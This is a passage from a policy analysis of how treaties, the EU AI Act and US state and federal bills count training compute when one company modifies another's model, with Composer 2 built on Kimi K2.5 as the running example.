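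Other parts of the draft make this difficult. Each of the twenty runs would need prior approval, and an inspector could refuse the fifth after seeing the first four. Runs of less than 10²² FLOP need no approval, but outside monitored facilities the draft allows no cluster larger than 16 H100s, which Scher and colleagues calculate would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP. At that rate, 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take more than three and a half years. In a large monitored facility, however, a company could finish a run just under 10²² FLOP in minutes, and Article IV requires no approval for the next one. Inspectors watching the chips might well object, but they would be relying on their judgement rather than the text. The draft could fix this by adding a sentence to the definitions that counts all training of the same parameters since the agreement took effect as a single run.

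Pistillo and Villalobos cover instalments, since their 15 per cent applies to fine-tuning "in one instance or in the aggregate". But they were thinking of one developer building up its own model, and don't address whether one company's fine-tuning should count towards another's aggregate. If it does, and the line is one third of the original base, Y crosses it in the example, because X and Y together have by then added 60 per cent. Y would then have to account for the whole 60 per cent, even though X added half of it.

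If each modifier instead compares the compute it adds with the total for the model it received, each step can multiply that total by up to 4/3 without an entry in the account. Starting from 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, two such steps can bring the total to 1.07 × 10²⁵, which is over the cap in the example, and ten can bring it to about 1.07 × 10²⁶, nearly eighteen times the original.

Only the whole-model rule makes it pointless to split the work among companies, because the last modifier's entry is the same however many took part. The rule also puts the whole consequence on that last modifier, so Z is the only one in breach even though it did as much training as X and Y. This makes some sense, because Z alone could have kept the model under the cap by stopping. But Z can be expected to stop only if it knows that the version it downloaded had already used 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

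### Late entrants

Pistillo and Villalobos defend their proposal partly on grounds of fairness, arguing that two models with the same capabilities should have the same obligations, however their developers achieved those capabilities. This is a good argument for counting the base, but a government deciding whether to sign will also ask what is fair between states, not only between models.

The whole-model rule would tightly limit a country whose companies only adapt open-weight models to the national language. Each adaptation of K2.5 takes 2 × 10²² FLOP. If the treaty gave every state an allowance of 10²⁵ FLOP, the country could adapt K2.5 only once under the whole-model rule, but 500 times under the added-compute rule. The whole-model rule would also give the country about the same entry for one adaptation as Moonshot's home state would have for creating K2.5.

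The added-compute rule is generous to latecomers, who benefit from compute they never paid for. The early states can hardly complain about models that their own companies chose to give away. They might object if a rival used the saving to build a more capable model, which is roughly what an American company did when it built Composer 2 on a Chinese base model.

MIRI's draft sets uniform limits but preserves the lead of states whose companies trained models above 10²⁴ FLOP before the agreement. Those states would keep their models, including those whose weights are secret. A late entrant could use the published models and modify them slightly, but could never train an equivalent. Scher and colleagues compare their cap to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which also set limits below what states already had. That treaty required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of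 capital ships, whereas MIRI's draft doesn't require anyone to scrap anything, because published weights can't be recalled.

### Separate counts for states and models

Much of the conflict between the rules comes from using one number for two purposes. A treaty could keep two separate numbers. Each state's ledger would record only M for every run the state answers for. A separate record for each model would keep the running total, B plus everything that successive modifiers had added, and the cap on models would apply to that total.

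In the example, the four ledgers would show 6.0, 1.8, 1.8 and 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which add up to the 11.4 × 10²⁴ that the chips performed. The model's record would stand at 9.6 × 10²⁴ when Z downloaded it. Z could add at most 4 × 10²³ to that model, or go back to the original base, which doesn't include X's and Y's work, and add 4 × 10²⁴. The cap would limit how much training accumulates in any one line of descent, but any number of companies could start their own lines. The language adapters would enter 2 × 10²² each and stay well below the cap on models.

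Aguirre's scheme already has something like this division. Whoever has custody of the chips reports the total computation done on them, first to a national agency and later to an international one as well. The cap of 10²⁷ applies to all the computation in a model's history. He doesn't propose an allowance for each state, but the chip reports would provide the figures for one.

A mixed rule would still need an exception for base models that are already over the cap when the treaty takes effect, or that later come from countries outside it. MIRI's 10²³ FLOP could be the limit on further training under this exception, if it applied to the total across all runs rather than to each run. Otherwise, developers could again avoid the limit by splitting training into a series of small runs.

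The larger difficulty is that each model's record depends on B, which roughly doubles for K2.5 if it includes K2. Under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, a modifier would appear to have 7.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP left without K2 and only 4.0 × 10²⁴ with it. MIRI acknowledges that the methods for counting FLOP still contain ambiguities, but this one would be harmless under the added-compute rule alone. Distillation raises a similar problem. A teacher's compute would never enter the ledger of the student's state, because no chips there performed it, but negotiators would have to decide whether it belongs in the student's own record. If they followed Aguirre and included it, a small model trained on the outputs of a very large one could exceed the cap within the first day of training.

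## When does the EU treat a modifier as the provider of a new model?

The European Union already applies a threshold rule to modified models, but to decide which company has legal duties rather than to cap compute. Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A modifier takes on these duties only if the European Commission considers it the provider of a new model. The Commission's main test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

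### From "significant change" to one third

Under Article 3(3) of the Act, the provider is the person or body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. This applies whether or not users pay. Recital 97, part of the explanatory text that precedes the articles, adds that such models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models". The Act doesn't specify how much modification makes a model new.

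The Commission filled this gap in July 2025. In the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes the provider only if its work leads to a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. The Commission took the idea from the EU's general product rules, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type. Since a company can't easily measure a change in generality, the Commission added an indicative criterion that compares added compute (M) with original compute (B):

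M > B/3

"Indicative" means that the Commission could reach a different conclusion in a particular case. The guidelines don't bind anyone, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. In its FAQ, which is less flexible, the Commission writes that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute. If a company changed a model drastically using 30 per cent of the original compute, it could cite the FAQ to argue that it isn't a provider, and the Commission could cite the guidelines to argue that it is.

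The Commission decides case by case who counts as the modifier when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service. Control over the weights may be an important factor. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and trains it on their own machines clearly has that control.

The European Commission chose a ratio to treat large and small models alike. Training a larger model on the same data takes more compute, so its modifiers would reach a fixed threshold after training on less data. With a ratio, a modifier of any model reaches the threshold when it has trained on roughly a third as much data as the original developer.

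The Commission justifies the figure of one third by saying that it expects a modification of that size to change the model significantly and to involve a lot of new data, which matters for copyright. It offers no measurement to support the figure, whereas Pistillo and Villalobos derived their 15 per cent from data.

### When the modifier does not know B

A modifier can apply the criterion only if it knows or can estimate B. Otherwise, the Commission replaces B with one of the Act's general thresholds. For a base model with systemic risk, the cutoff is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or 3.3 × 10²⁴. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or 3.3 × 10²².

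These fallbacks are nearly always stricter than the ratio. For Kimi K2.5, the ratio gives a threshold of 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 10 trillion tokens. If Moonshot had published too little for a modifier to estimate B, the threshold would be sixty times lower, at about 170 billion tokens. A company adapting the model to a new language might well use that many.

Modifiers therefore benefit from knowing B, but the Act gives them no clear right to it. According to the European Commission, the technical documentation that a provider prepares for the authorities covers the computational resources used in training. The separate documentation for companies that build on the model lists its intended tasks, technical integration and training data, but not compute. Providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk don't have to prepare either document, so a modifier of such a model must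 rely on what the developer chooses to publish.

The Commission also accepts any method of estimating compute that is accurate to within 30 per cent. If a modifier reports M/B as 0.30 and both figures are off by the full margin in opposite directions, the true ratio could be as low as 0.16 or as high as 0.56. Near the threshold, two companies could make the same modification and honestly reach different conclusions about whether they are providers.

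### Which operations count

The guidelines define training compute in two ways. For a model without systemic risk, it is the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. For a model with systemic risk, or to determine whether a model has it, the developer must count cumulative compute, which generally means all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

The cumulative total includes compute used to generate synthetic training data that isn't public. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. It may leave out failed experiments, safety testing and the compute used to train a teacher model for distillation. Aguirre, unlike the Commission, would count the teacher's training compute. Every operation counts equally, whatever the number format, so Cursor's 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic would need no conversion.

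The same modification can therefore have two values of M, a smaller one for deciding whether the modifier is a provider and a larger one for deciding whether the model has systemic risk. The guidelines don't mention the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning. These seem to belong in the cumulative total because they contribute to capabilities, but whether they "directly" contribute to parameter updates is debatable.

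### What a new provider has to do

A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes, under recital 109 of the Act. Its copyright policy and summary of training data likewise cover only the data it used. A modifier with no establishment in the EU must also appoint a representative there. Moonshot's duties for K2.5 would continue, and the modifier would not have to document that model's training again.

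Modifiers face much heavier duties when the base model has systemic risk and they add more than a third of that model's compute. The Commission then presumes that the new model has systemic risk too, so the modifier must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission reasons that the original developer could not have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risk.

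Orrick points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines name a party responsible for modifications below the one-third threshold. The firm takes this to imply that the original provider remains responsible for a model that someone else has changed. For an open-weight model this makes little sense in practice, because the developer may not know that the modified version exists. The model in use would then differ from the one described in the documentation, and might have different biases.

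### The original developer's own training

The one-third rule doesn't apply to the company that made the base model. The European Commission considers a model's life to begin with the large pre-training run that builds its general capabilities. Anything the provider, or another company acting on its behalf, does to the model afterwards counts as development of the same model, whether before or after release and however much compute it takes.

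Moonshot roughly doubled the compute behind Kimi K2 when it made K2.5. On the most natural reading of the guidelines, the two are one model, although one could argue that training K2.5 on 15 trillion more tokens was a second large pre-training run. If an unrelated company had done the same work, it would have used about three times the one-third compute threshold and become the provider of a new model.

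This can also affect deadlines. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies that deadline throughout the model's life, including to later versions. If K2 was on the market in time, K2.5 would share the later deadline. A modifier that launched its own version in 2026 would have had to comply from the start.

Treating K2 and K2.5 as one model also settles, for anyone estimating B, that K2's compute belongs in it.

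### Developers that exclude the EU market

A company can also become a model's provider without training it. If a developer outside the EU supplies a model to another non-EU company, which builds it into a product and sells the product in the EU, the Commission considers the model to be on the EU market and the original developer to be its provider. This applies even if the developer never dealt with a European customer.

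The developer can avoid this by excluding distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". If it does, the company that brings the product to the EU becomes the provider of the model, even if its M is zero. The guidelines limit a modifier's duties to its own changes, but their section on excluded markets has no equivalent limit. The new provider might therefore have to document another company's training, perhaps without access to the records. The Commission doesn't say whether a sentence in an open-weight model's licence is enough to exclude the EU when anyone there can still download the files.

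### How the rule changed

The Commission's first version of the rule used fixed amounts of compute. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, set them out in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, which ran from 22 April to 22 May 2025. A model counted as general-purpose from 10²² FLOP, and anyone who used more than a third of that amount (roughly 3 × 10²¹ FLOP) to modify one took on a provider's ordinary duties. If the base model already had systemic risk, the duties for systemic risk applied when the modification used more than a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. If it didn't, those duties applied when the compute used for the base model and the modification together exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, provided the modifier could be expected to know the base model's compute.

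The final guidelines raised the general-purpose threshold tenfold and changed the basis of the modifier's threshold. The draft set it at a third of a fixed legal threshold, whereas the final guidelines set it at a third of B, the compute that the original developer actually used. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) describes the one-third threshold as the same in both versions, but only the fraction stayed the same. The table shows how much difference the new basis makes. The figures for K2.5 and K3 are estimates, and the last row is hypothetical.

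| Base model | B (FLOP) | Draft: M for ordinary duties | Draft: M for systemic-risk duties | Final: M to become provider, B known | Final: same, B unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²¹ | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²² |
| Kimi K3 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²¹ | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Very large model | 3 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²¹ | 3 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

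Under the draft, a company would have become a provider by training K2.5 on about 15 billion new tokens, or a model with one billion parameters on about 500 billion. The ratio removed that difference. The draft also applied a version of the rule to the original developer, whose later training could produce a "distinct model" if it used enough compute. The Commission dropped this from the final version.

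It also dropped the test that added B and M for modifiers, which seems to have left a gap. In the earlier example, a modifier adds 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to a base of 8 × 10²⁴. The total is above the systemic-risk threshold, so under the draft the modifier would have had to assess the risks. Under the final guidelines, the modifier normally isn't a provider because it has added less than a third of the base model's compute, and the original developer's model is still below 10²⁵. Neither company has the duties for systemic risk unless the Commission decides that the change was significant anyway. A single modifier can create this gap with any base model between 7.5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP.

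The Commission published the guidelines on 18 July 2025, though formally it approved the content of a draft. The official download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), has the approval in English and the guidelines in all 24 official languages, but lists no separate adoption date.

### The 2026 amendment and enforcement

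The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but the changes do not seem to have affected modifiers. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July. According to *EU AI Act News* (2026), an overview by the law firm Mayer Brown, it mainly postpones the rules on high-risk AI systems and bans systems that create non-consensual intimate images. The overview still gives 10²³ FLOP as the general-purpose threshold. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide that lists eleven changes, says the amendment rolled back nothing already in force. The duties of model providers had by then been in force for almost a year. The one-third criterion appears only in the guidelines, so the Commission can revise it without new legislation.

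Before the amendment, the AI Office already had sole authority over most AI products whose maker also provides the underlying model. In the amendment's recitals, the European Union extends this authority to products whose maker belongs to the same corporate group as the model's provider, with some exceptions. If a modifier becomes the provider of a new model, the AI Office, rather than a national authority, may therefore supervise its product as well as its model.

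Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order a model's withdrawal and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers if those fail, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* that the office was expected to begin with issues common to all providers, such as safety and security. Disputes over who counts as a provider are probably not its first concern, and no published case appears to have tested the one-third criterion yet.

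A case could also start with a complaint. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes an official channel through which companies that build products on a general-purpose model can now report the model's provider. If a modifier has become a provider, its business customers could use the channel against it.

According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office's FAQ on general-purpose models makes a modifier's obligations depend on the extent of the modification and on who has operational control of the resulting system. These criteria are broader than M/B, which suggests that the AI Office doesn't intend to rely on compute alone.

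### Composer 2 under the EU rule

Composer 2 is almost certainly a general-purpose model. It generates text, which in the European Commission's definition includes code, and its training used far more than 10²³ FLOP. The definition excludes models that can perform only a narrow range of tasks, so Cursor could argue that Composer 2 is good only at programming. In its draft guidelines, the AI Office gave the example of a model trained only on code, which might not count as general-purpose. The final guidelines no longer include this example, and it would not have fitted Composer 2 well, since Cursor started from a base model with broad general knowledge.

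If Cursor offers Composer 2 to customers in the EU, it is also the model's provider. It sells the model under its own name, and its M is about three times B, or nine times the one-third line. The uncertainties in Cursor's figures don't change this. If the attempts generated during reinforcement learning don't count, the rest of M would still be above the line unless those attempts made up 89 per cent of the total. By the usual estimate of operations per token, generation would be only a quarter of the total if Cursor trained once on every token. Leaving out unused attempts would lower M further, but hardly by enough.

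When a developer starts from existing weights, the Commission requires it to count the compute used to train them towards the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Composer 2's total therefore includes Moonshot's compute and comes to about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On the main estimate, Cursor's own 1.8 × 10²⁵ would have been enough to cross the threshold. On the lowest estimate, which assumes that Cursor left K2 out when it calculated the shares, Cursor's own compute is only 8.8 × 10²⁴, and Moonshot's 6.0 × 10²⁴ takes the total over the threshold, to about 1.5 × 10²⁵.

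Cursor could contest the classification, but it would bear the burden of proof. It would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that Composer 2 would cross the threshold, possibly before training began, and it could submit evidence that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones. Safety measures wouldn't help its case, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing systemic risk, not as evidence that a model has none. But the standard rises as the best models improve, and a programming model trained with 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP might well not match them.

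The EU applies all three of the counting rules described for treaties to the same model, and the combination works because each is used for a separate question. A threshold rule determines whether Cursor is a provider, a whole-model rule determines whether Composer 2 is presumed to have systemic risk, and something like the added-compute rule limits the ordinary documentation to Cursor's own work.

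### Where the ratio breaks down

Suppose a company uses 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶. It has added 30 per cent, so it isn't a provider under the Commission's criterion, even though the added compute alone is nine times the amount at which the Act presumes systemic risk. A company that trained a model from scratch with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have to notify the Commission and assess the risks. The modifier would have no such duties, despite using about eight times as much compute. Its added compute is 27 times the threshold in the draft.

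Whether the modifier counts as a provider can depend on whether it knows B, the compute used to train the original model. If the original developer keeps B secret and the modifier can't estimate it, the fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP applies and the modifier is a provider. If the developer then discloses B, the modifier no longer has a provider's duties, although the model and its risks are the same.

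The Commission's reasoning suggests that the one-third threshold is too high for very large models. The Commission holds modifiers above it responsible because the original developer can't foresee what such a large modification will do. This justifies the threshold only if the developer can foresee the effects of any smaller modification. That is plausible when a company fine-tunes a model on a few thousand documents, but much less so when it uses 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train the model on data and tasks the developer has never seen. The Commission could solve this by adding an absolute limit, so that a modifier counts as a provider if M exceeds either a third of B or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. This would keep the ratio for small base models and restore the draft's limit for large ones.

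The Commission wanted a high threshold so that companies could build on existing models without taking on a provider's paperwork. It says in its FAQ that the threshold spares the vast majority of developers an excessive burden. A spokesperson similarly told reporters that many businesses in the EU don't develop their own general-purpose models (The Stack, *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*). The Commission expected few modifications to reach one third in 2025 and described the criterion as mainly forward-looking. Within a year, Composer 2 exceeded the one-third threshold ninefold.

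The guidelines still let the Commission act below one third, because the underlying test is whether the change is significant. The Commission could look at what the modified model does, and it has said that it may change its approach as the technology develops. But a company planning a modification can't know how the Commission would use that discretion, and a clear number was supposed to prevent this uncertainty.

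### Duties that depend on the market

The rule applies to companies that supply models to the EU, wherever the companies and their chips are. Cursor would have the same duties towards its European customers if it had trained Composer 2 entirely in the United States. If it had never offered the model in the EU, it would have no provider duties there, even if all the chips had been in Europe. A laboratory that modifies a model for research and keeps the result to itself doesn't become a provider either, however much compute it uses.

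None of this adds an entry to any state's account. When Cursor becomes a provider, the United States takes on no obligation, China's position doesn't change, and the European states where some of the machines were located have nothing to report. The Act also doesn't cap training compute, so an entry would have no allowance to count against. A treaty could adopt the Commission's conventions for counting operations and its fallbacks for an unknown B almost unchanged, but it would need a different trigger, such as the start of a training run, and its own rule for deciding which state makes the entry.

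## How do American rules treat a model built on someone else's?

American rules on frontier models mostly apply from 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Like the EU's rules, they impose duties on companies, not states. They differ on whether a company that modifies another developer's model must count the compute that developer used. Composer 2 can serve as a test case, with about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP added to a base model trained with 6 × 10²⁴.

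### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Executive Order 14110, President Biden's since-rescinded order on AI, used the same threshold (DLA Piper, 2025) but left open whether fine-tuning counted.

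California's wording doesn't require the same company to have done both the original training and the modification, so the natural reading is that Moonshot's operations count towards the total for a model that Cursor builds on K2.5. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also describes the threshold as cumulative.

The duties, however, fall on a "frontier developer", defined as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model "with respect to which the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. Cursor did not use the operations that Moonshot performed. If one company trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and another adds 6 × 10²⁵ more, the result is a frontier model, but neither company has used 10²⁶. On this reading, the model has no frontier developer under California law, so nobody has to report on it.

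The more convincing reading of the condition is that a developer counts only its own operations. The condition could also be read as referring back to the threshold, which includes the original training run, so that a modifier inherits that compute along with the weights. But then anyone who briefly fine-tuned an open-weight frontier model would be a frontier developer, which fits poorly with the legislature's stated aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The condition would also add nothing to the words before it, and courts try to give every clause some effect.

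Under SB 53, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model "or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk if its group had revenues above 500 million dollars in the previous year. Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a blog post, asks whether the original developer has to update its report when a stranger modifies the model, perhaps anonymously. The enacted text suggests it does not, because the duty arises when a frontier developer deploys a model, and the original developer does not deploy the stranger's version.

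The same clause isn't limited to a company's own models. A company that is already a frontier developer because of another model would therefore seem to have to report on any substantially modified frontier model it deploys, however little compute it added, while a start-up that made the same change would not. The Act also adds together the revenues of companies under common control but has no such provision for their compute. A group could try to have one subsidiary train a model to 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and another continue from there, although a parent company that ordered both runs might count as having "initiated" the whole training.

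California may revise these definitions. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must review them every year and consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Including B in the count makes both difficult when the original developer keeps B secret.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York at first went further than California on derived models. The RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of compute. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), it also covered any model derived from a frontier model through knowledge distillation, so even a small model could have counted as a frontier model.

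An amendment signed on 27 March 2026 removed the cost threshold and the distillation clause. New York's definition of a frontier model now matches California's almost word for word, and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* quotes the same phrase about "a preceding foundation model". A distilled model now qualifies as a frontier model only if its own training exceeds 10²⁶ operations, since the definition doesn't mention the teacher's compute.

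New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to models developed, deployed or operating in the state, so it can cover a model trained abroad. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's alert, summarises the definition of a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model. If the full definition includes California's condition about the compute that person used, the two states treat modifiers alike. Otherwise, the second company in the example above would have duties in New York but not in California.

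### The FRONTIER Act in Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in its July text, also counts the original run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other substantial modification". LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, from both parties. The bill defines a frontier developer as any entity in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained a frontier model, or begun to, "using a quantity of computing power" that meets the threshold. Unlike California's law, it doesn't specify that the developer itself must have used that much. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) omits the quoted phrase, which favours a broad reading in which a company that took someone else's model past 10²⁶ would be a frontier developer. But a court could read the phrase as meaning the developer's own compute, which would leave the bill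 with the same gap as SB 53.

On the broad reading, even a company that only lightly fine-tuned a finished frontier model would be a frontier developer. But the bill reserves some of the heaviest duties, such as a published risk framework and a yearly independent audit, for large developers. A large developer, together with its affiliates, must have had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. Spending on fine-tuning and modification counts toward the billion, but an unrelated base developer's spending doesn't, so a company that downloads its base model for free can stay below the spending threshold for longer than one that trains from scratch.

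The bill defines "substantial modification" less carefully, as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature, that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Releasing weights takes no training compute, so it is unclear what such a change would add to the count. The definition also applies only to frontier models, whereas the count can start from any earlier foundation model. The July text leaves the detailed criteria to the Commerce Department, which would have 180 days to write them.

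Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists it with two newer proposals, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so anyone who modifies a model might have to apply both a federal definition and California's to it.

### California's vetoed SB 1047

California's earlier bill, SB 1047, dealt with modifiers more directly, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over 100 million dollars to train. A copy of a covered model fine-tuned with fewer than 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have been a "covered model derivative" (Foley & Lardner, 2024). Fine-tuning with 3 × 10²⁵ operations or more would have created a new covered model and made the modifier its developer. In later versions of the bill, the fine-tuning also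 had to cost at least ten million dollars to have this effect.

Below that threshold, responsibility stayed with the original developer. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have barred a developer from releasing a covered model or its derivatives if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This was a heavy burden for open-weight developers, who would have had to consider, before publishing the weights, what others might do to the model with up to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, five times the compute behind K2.5.

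The threshold was a fixed amount of compute, whereas the EU's is one third of the compute used to train the original model. For the smallest covered model, the fixed amount was 30 per cent of the original compute, close to the European figure, but for a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP it was only 3 per cent. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have had a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, set both compute thresholds from 2027.

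The fine-tuning clause applied only when the base was a covered model. A company could have added 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to K2.5 without triggering it, even though the same addition to a covered model would have made that company the developer.

### The export rule on model weights

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which the government has since rescinded. The rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, counting pre-training and all later training. Its technical notes derive the formula 6ND for estimating training compute.

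Published weights were exempt. The bureau knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open weights outweighed their risks. Models derived from published weights were also exempt unless the additional training exceeded the higher of 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations and 25 per cent of a reference figure, which was not the compute of the particular base model. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a law firm's analysis, takes the reference figure to be the compute used to train the most advanced open-weight model. The rule's note refers to the compute needed to train an equally capable model by the most efficient published methods, which could be less. Either way, the percentage mattered only once the reference figure passed 10²⁶. The rule's introduction gives the fixed amount as 2 × 10²⁵, but the amount in the regulatory text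 is 2.5 × 10²⁵ and would normally prevail.

A derived model needed a licence only if the added compute exceeded this allowance and the total reached 10²⁶ FLOP. Adding 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to an open-weight base of 8 × 10²⁵ would have met both conditions. Adding 2 × 10²⁵ to a base of 9 × 10²⁵ gives the same total, but the modified model would have been exempt because the addition was within the allowance. The bureau also exempted any model trained with less compute than the reference figure.

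The rule also covered synthetic data. If more than 10 per cent of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to count the operations spent generating that data. If the generating model's weights were also unpublished, its training compute counted too, though no operation counted twice. If Cursor had used a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to write a fifth of Composer 2's training text, the closed model's compute alone would have put Composer 2 above 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule resembled Aguirre's proposal to count a teacher's compute, but it set a minimum share and made an exception for open-weight teachers.

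American export law covered closed weights produced abroad if they had been trained with 10²⁶ operations or more on chips subject to American controls, whatever the developer's nationality. The law continued to apply after further training, so a company that fine-tuned such a model on uncontrolled Chinese chips would still have needed an American licence to send it across a border, wherever the rule required one.

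Whoever exported the weights had to obtain the licence, even if someone else had trained the model. Companies based in the United States and 18 other places, including most of western Europe, Japan and Taiwan, could use an exception if they met security conditions. For companies based elsewhere, the bureau would normally refuse a licence. Giving foreign customers access to a model over the internet needed no licence, but copying its weights to a foreign data centre could require one. Cursor sent updated parameters to clusters in Europe during training, and for a large enough closed model each such transfer would have been an export.

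### The same modification under each text

On the figures estimated for Composer 2, and leaving aside any closed teacher model, none of the five texts would impose duties on anyone for Cursor's modification, because the original and added compute total only 24 per cent of 10²⁶ FLOP. In the EU, by contrast, Cursor is a provider whose model is presumed to have systemic risk. The five texts would differ if both amounts were five times as large, so that a company added 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to an open-weight model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and kept the result closed.

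| Text | Who is responsible, and for what | Threshold | Cursor's case | Five times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Frontier developer, for transparency and incident reports | Over 10²⁶ for the model and, probably, for the developer's own compute | Nobody | Probably nobody |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Frontier developer, for transparency; large ones also for safety protocols | Over 10²⁶ for the model | Nobody | Modifier, unless its own compute must exceed 10²⁶ |
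| FRONTIER Act, July text | Large frontier developer, for a risk framework and audits | Over 10²⁶ for the model and, possibly, for the developer's own compute | Nobody | Modifier, if large enough, unless its own compute must exceed 10²⁶ |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Original developer, for lightly modified copies; modifier, for a new covered model | 3 × 10²⁵ added to a covered model | Nobody | Probably nobody |
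| Export rule (rescinded) | Exporter, for a licence | 10²⁶ in total and more than the allowance added | Nobody | Modifier, if it exports the weights and no exemption applies |

SB 53 counts the whole model's compute to classify the model but, on the better reading, only the added compute to decide who has duties. New York also classifies a model by its total compute, and it assigns duties the same way as SB 53 if its definition of a developer has the same condition. On the broad reading, the July text of the FRONTIER Act comes closest to a pure whole-model rule, because total compute determines both whether the bill covers the model and who its developer is. On the narrow reading, it works like SB 53. The export rule used the whole-model count but added a threshold to protect people who modify open weights. SB 1047 had a threshold rule for modifiers of covered models.

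California's combination of rules lets a model pass the threshold of 10²⁶ operations without making any company responsible for it. The legislature could fix this by giving the duties to whichever company's training takes the total past the threshold. Companies that later made small changes to the model would still have no duties, but the company that crossed the threshold would need to know B before it started training.

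## Do compute thresholds catch the modifications that matter?

A threshold on added compute (M), or on its ratio to the original compute (M/B), works only if modifications that use more compute also change a model more. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that the two are only loosely related. Ten hours on one chip can transform a model's performance on a particular task, and one training run can use ten times as much compute as another and achieve less.

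The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, published an outside study, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*. In it, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) ask when a modified model behaves differently enough from the original to count as new under the AI Act. They propose measuring the change either directly or through proxies such as compute, but they tested no models. They see no objective point at which a modified model becomes a different one, and they set no threshold, which they consider a policy choice.

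### Measuring the change in behaviour

Their preferred direct measure is a capability profile, which gives a model a level in each of four broad cognitive domains, depending on how difficult a task it can handle. The distance between the original and the modified model is the sum of the differences:

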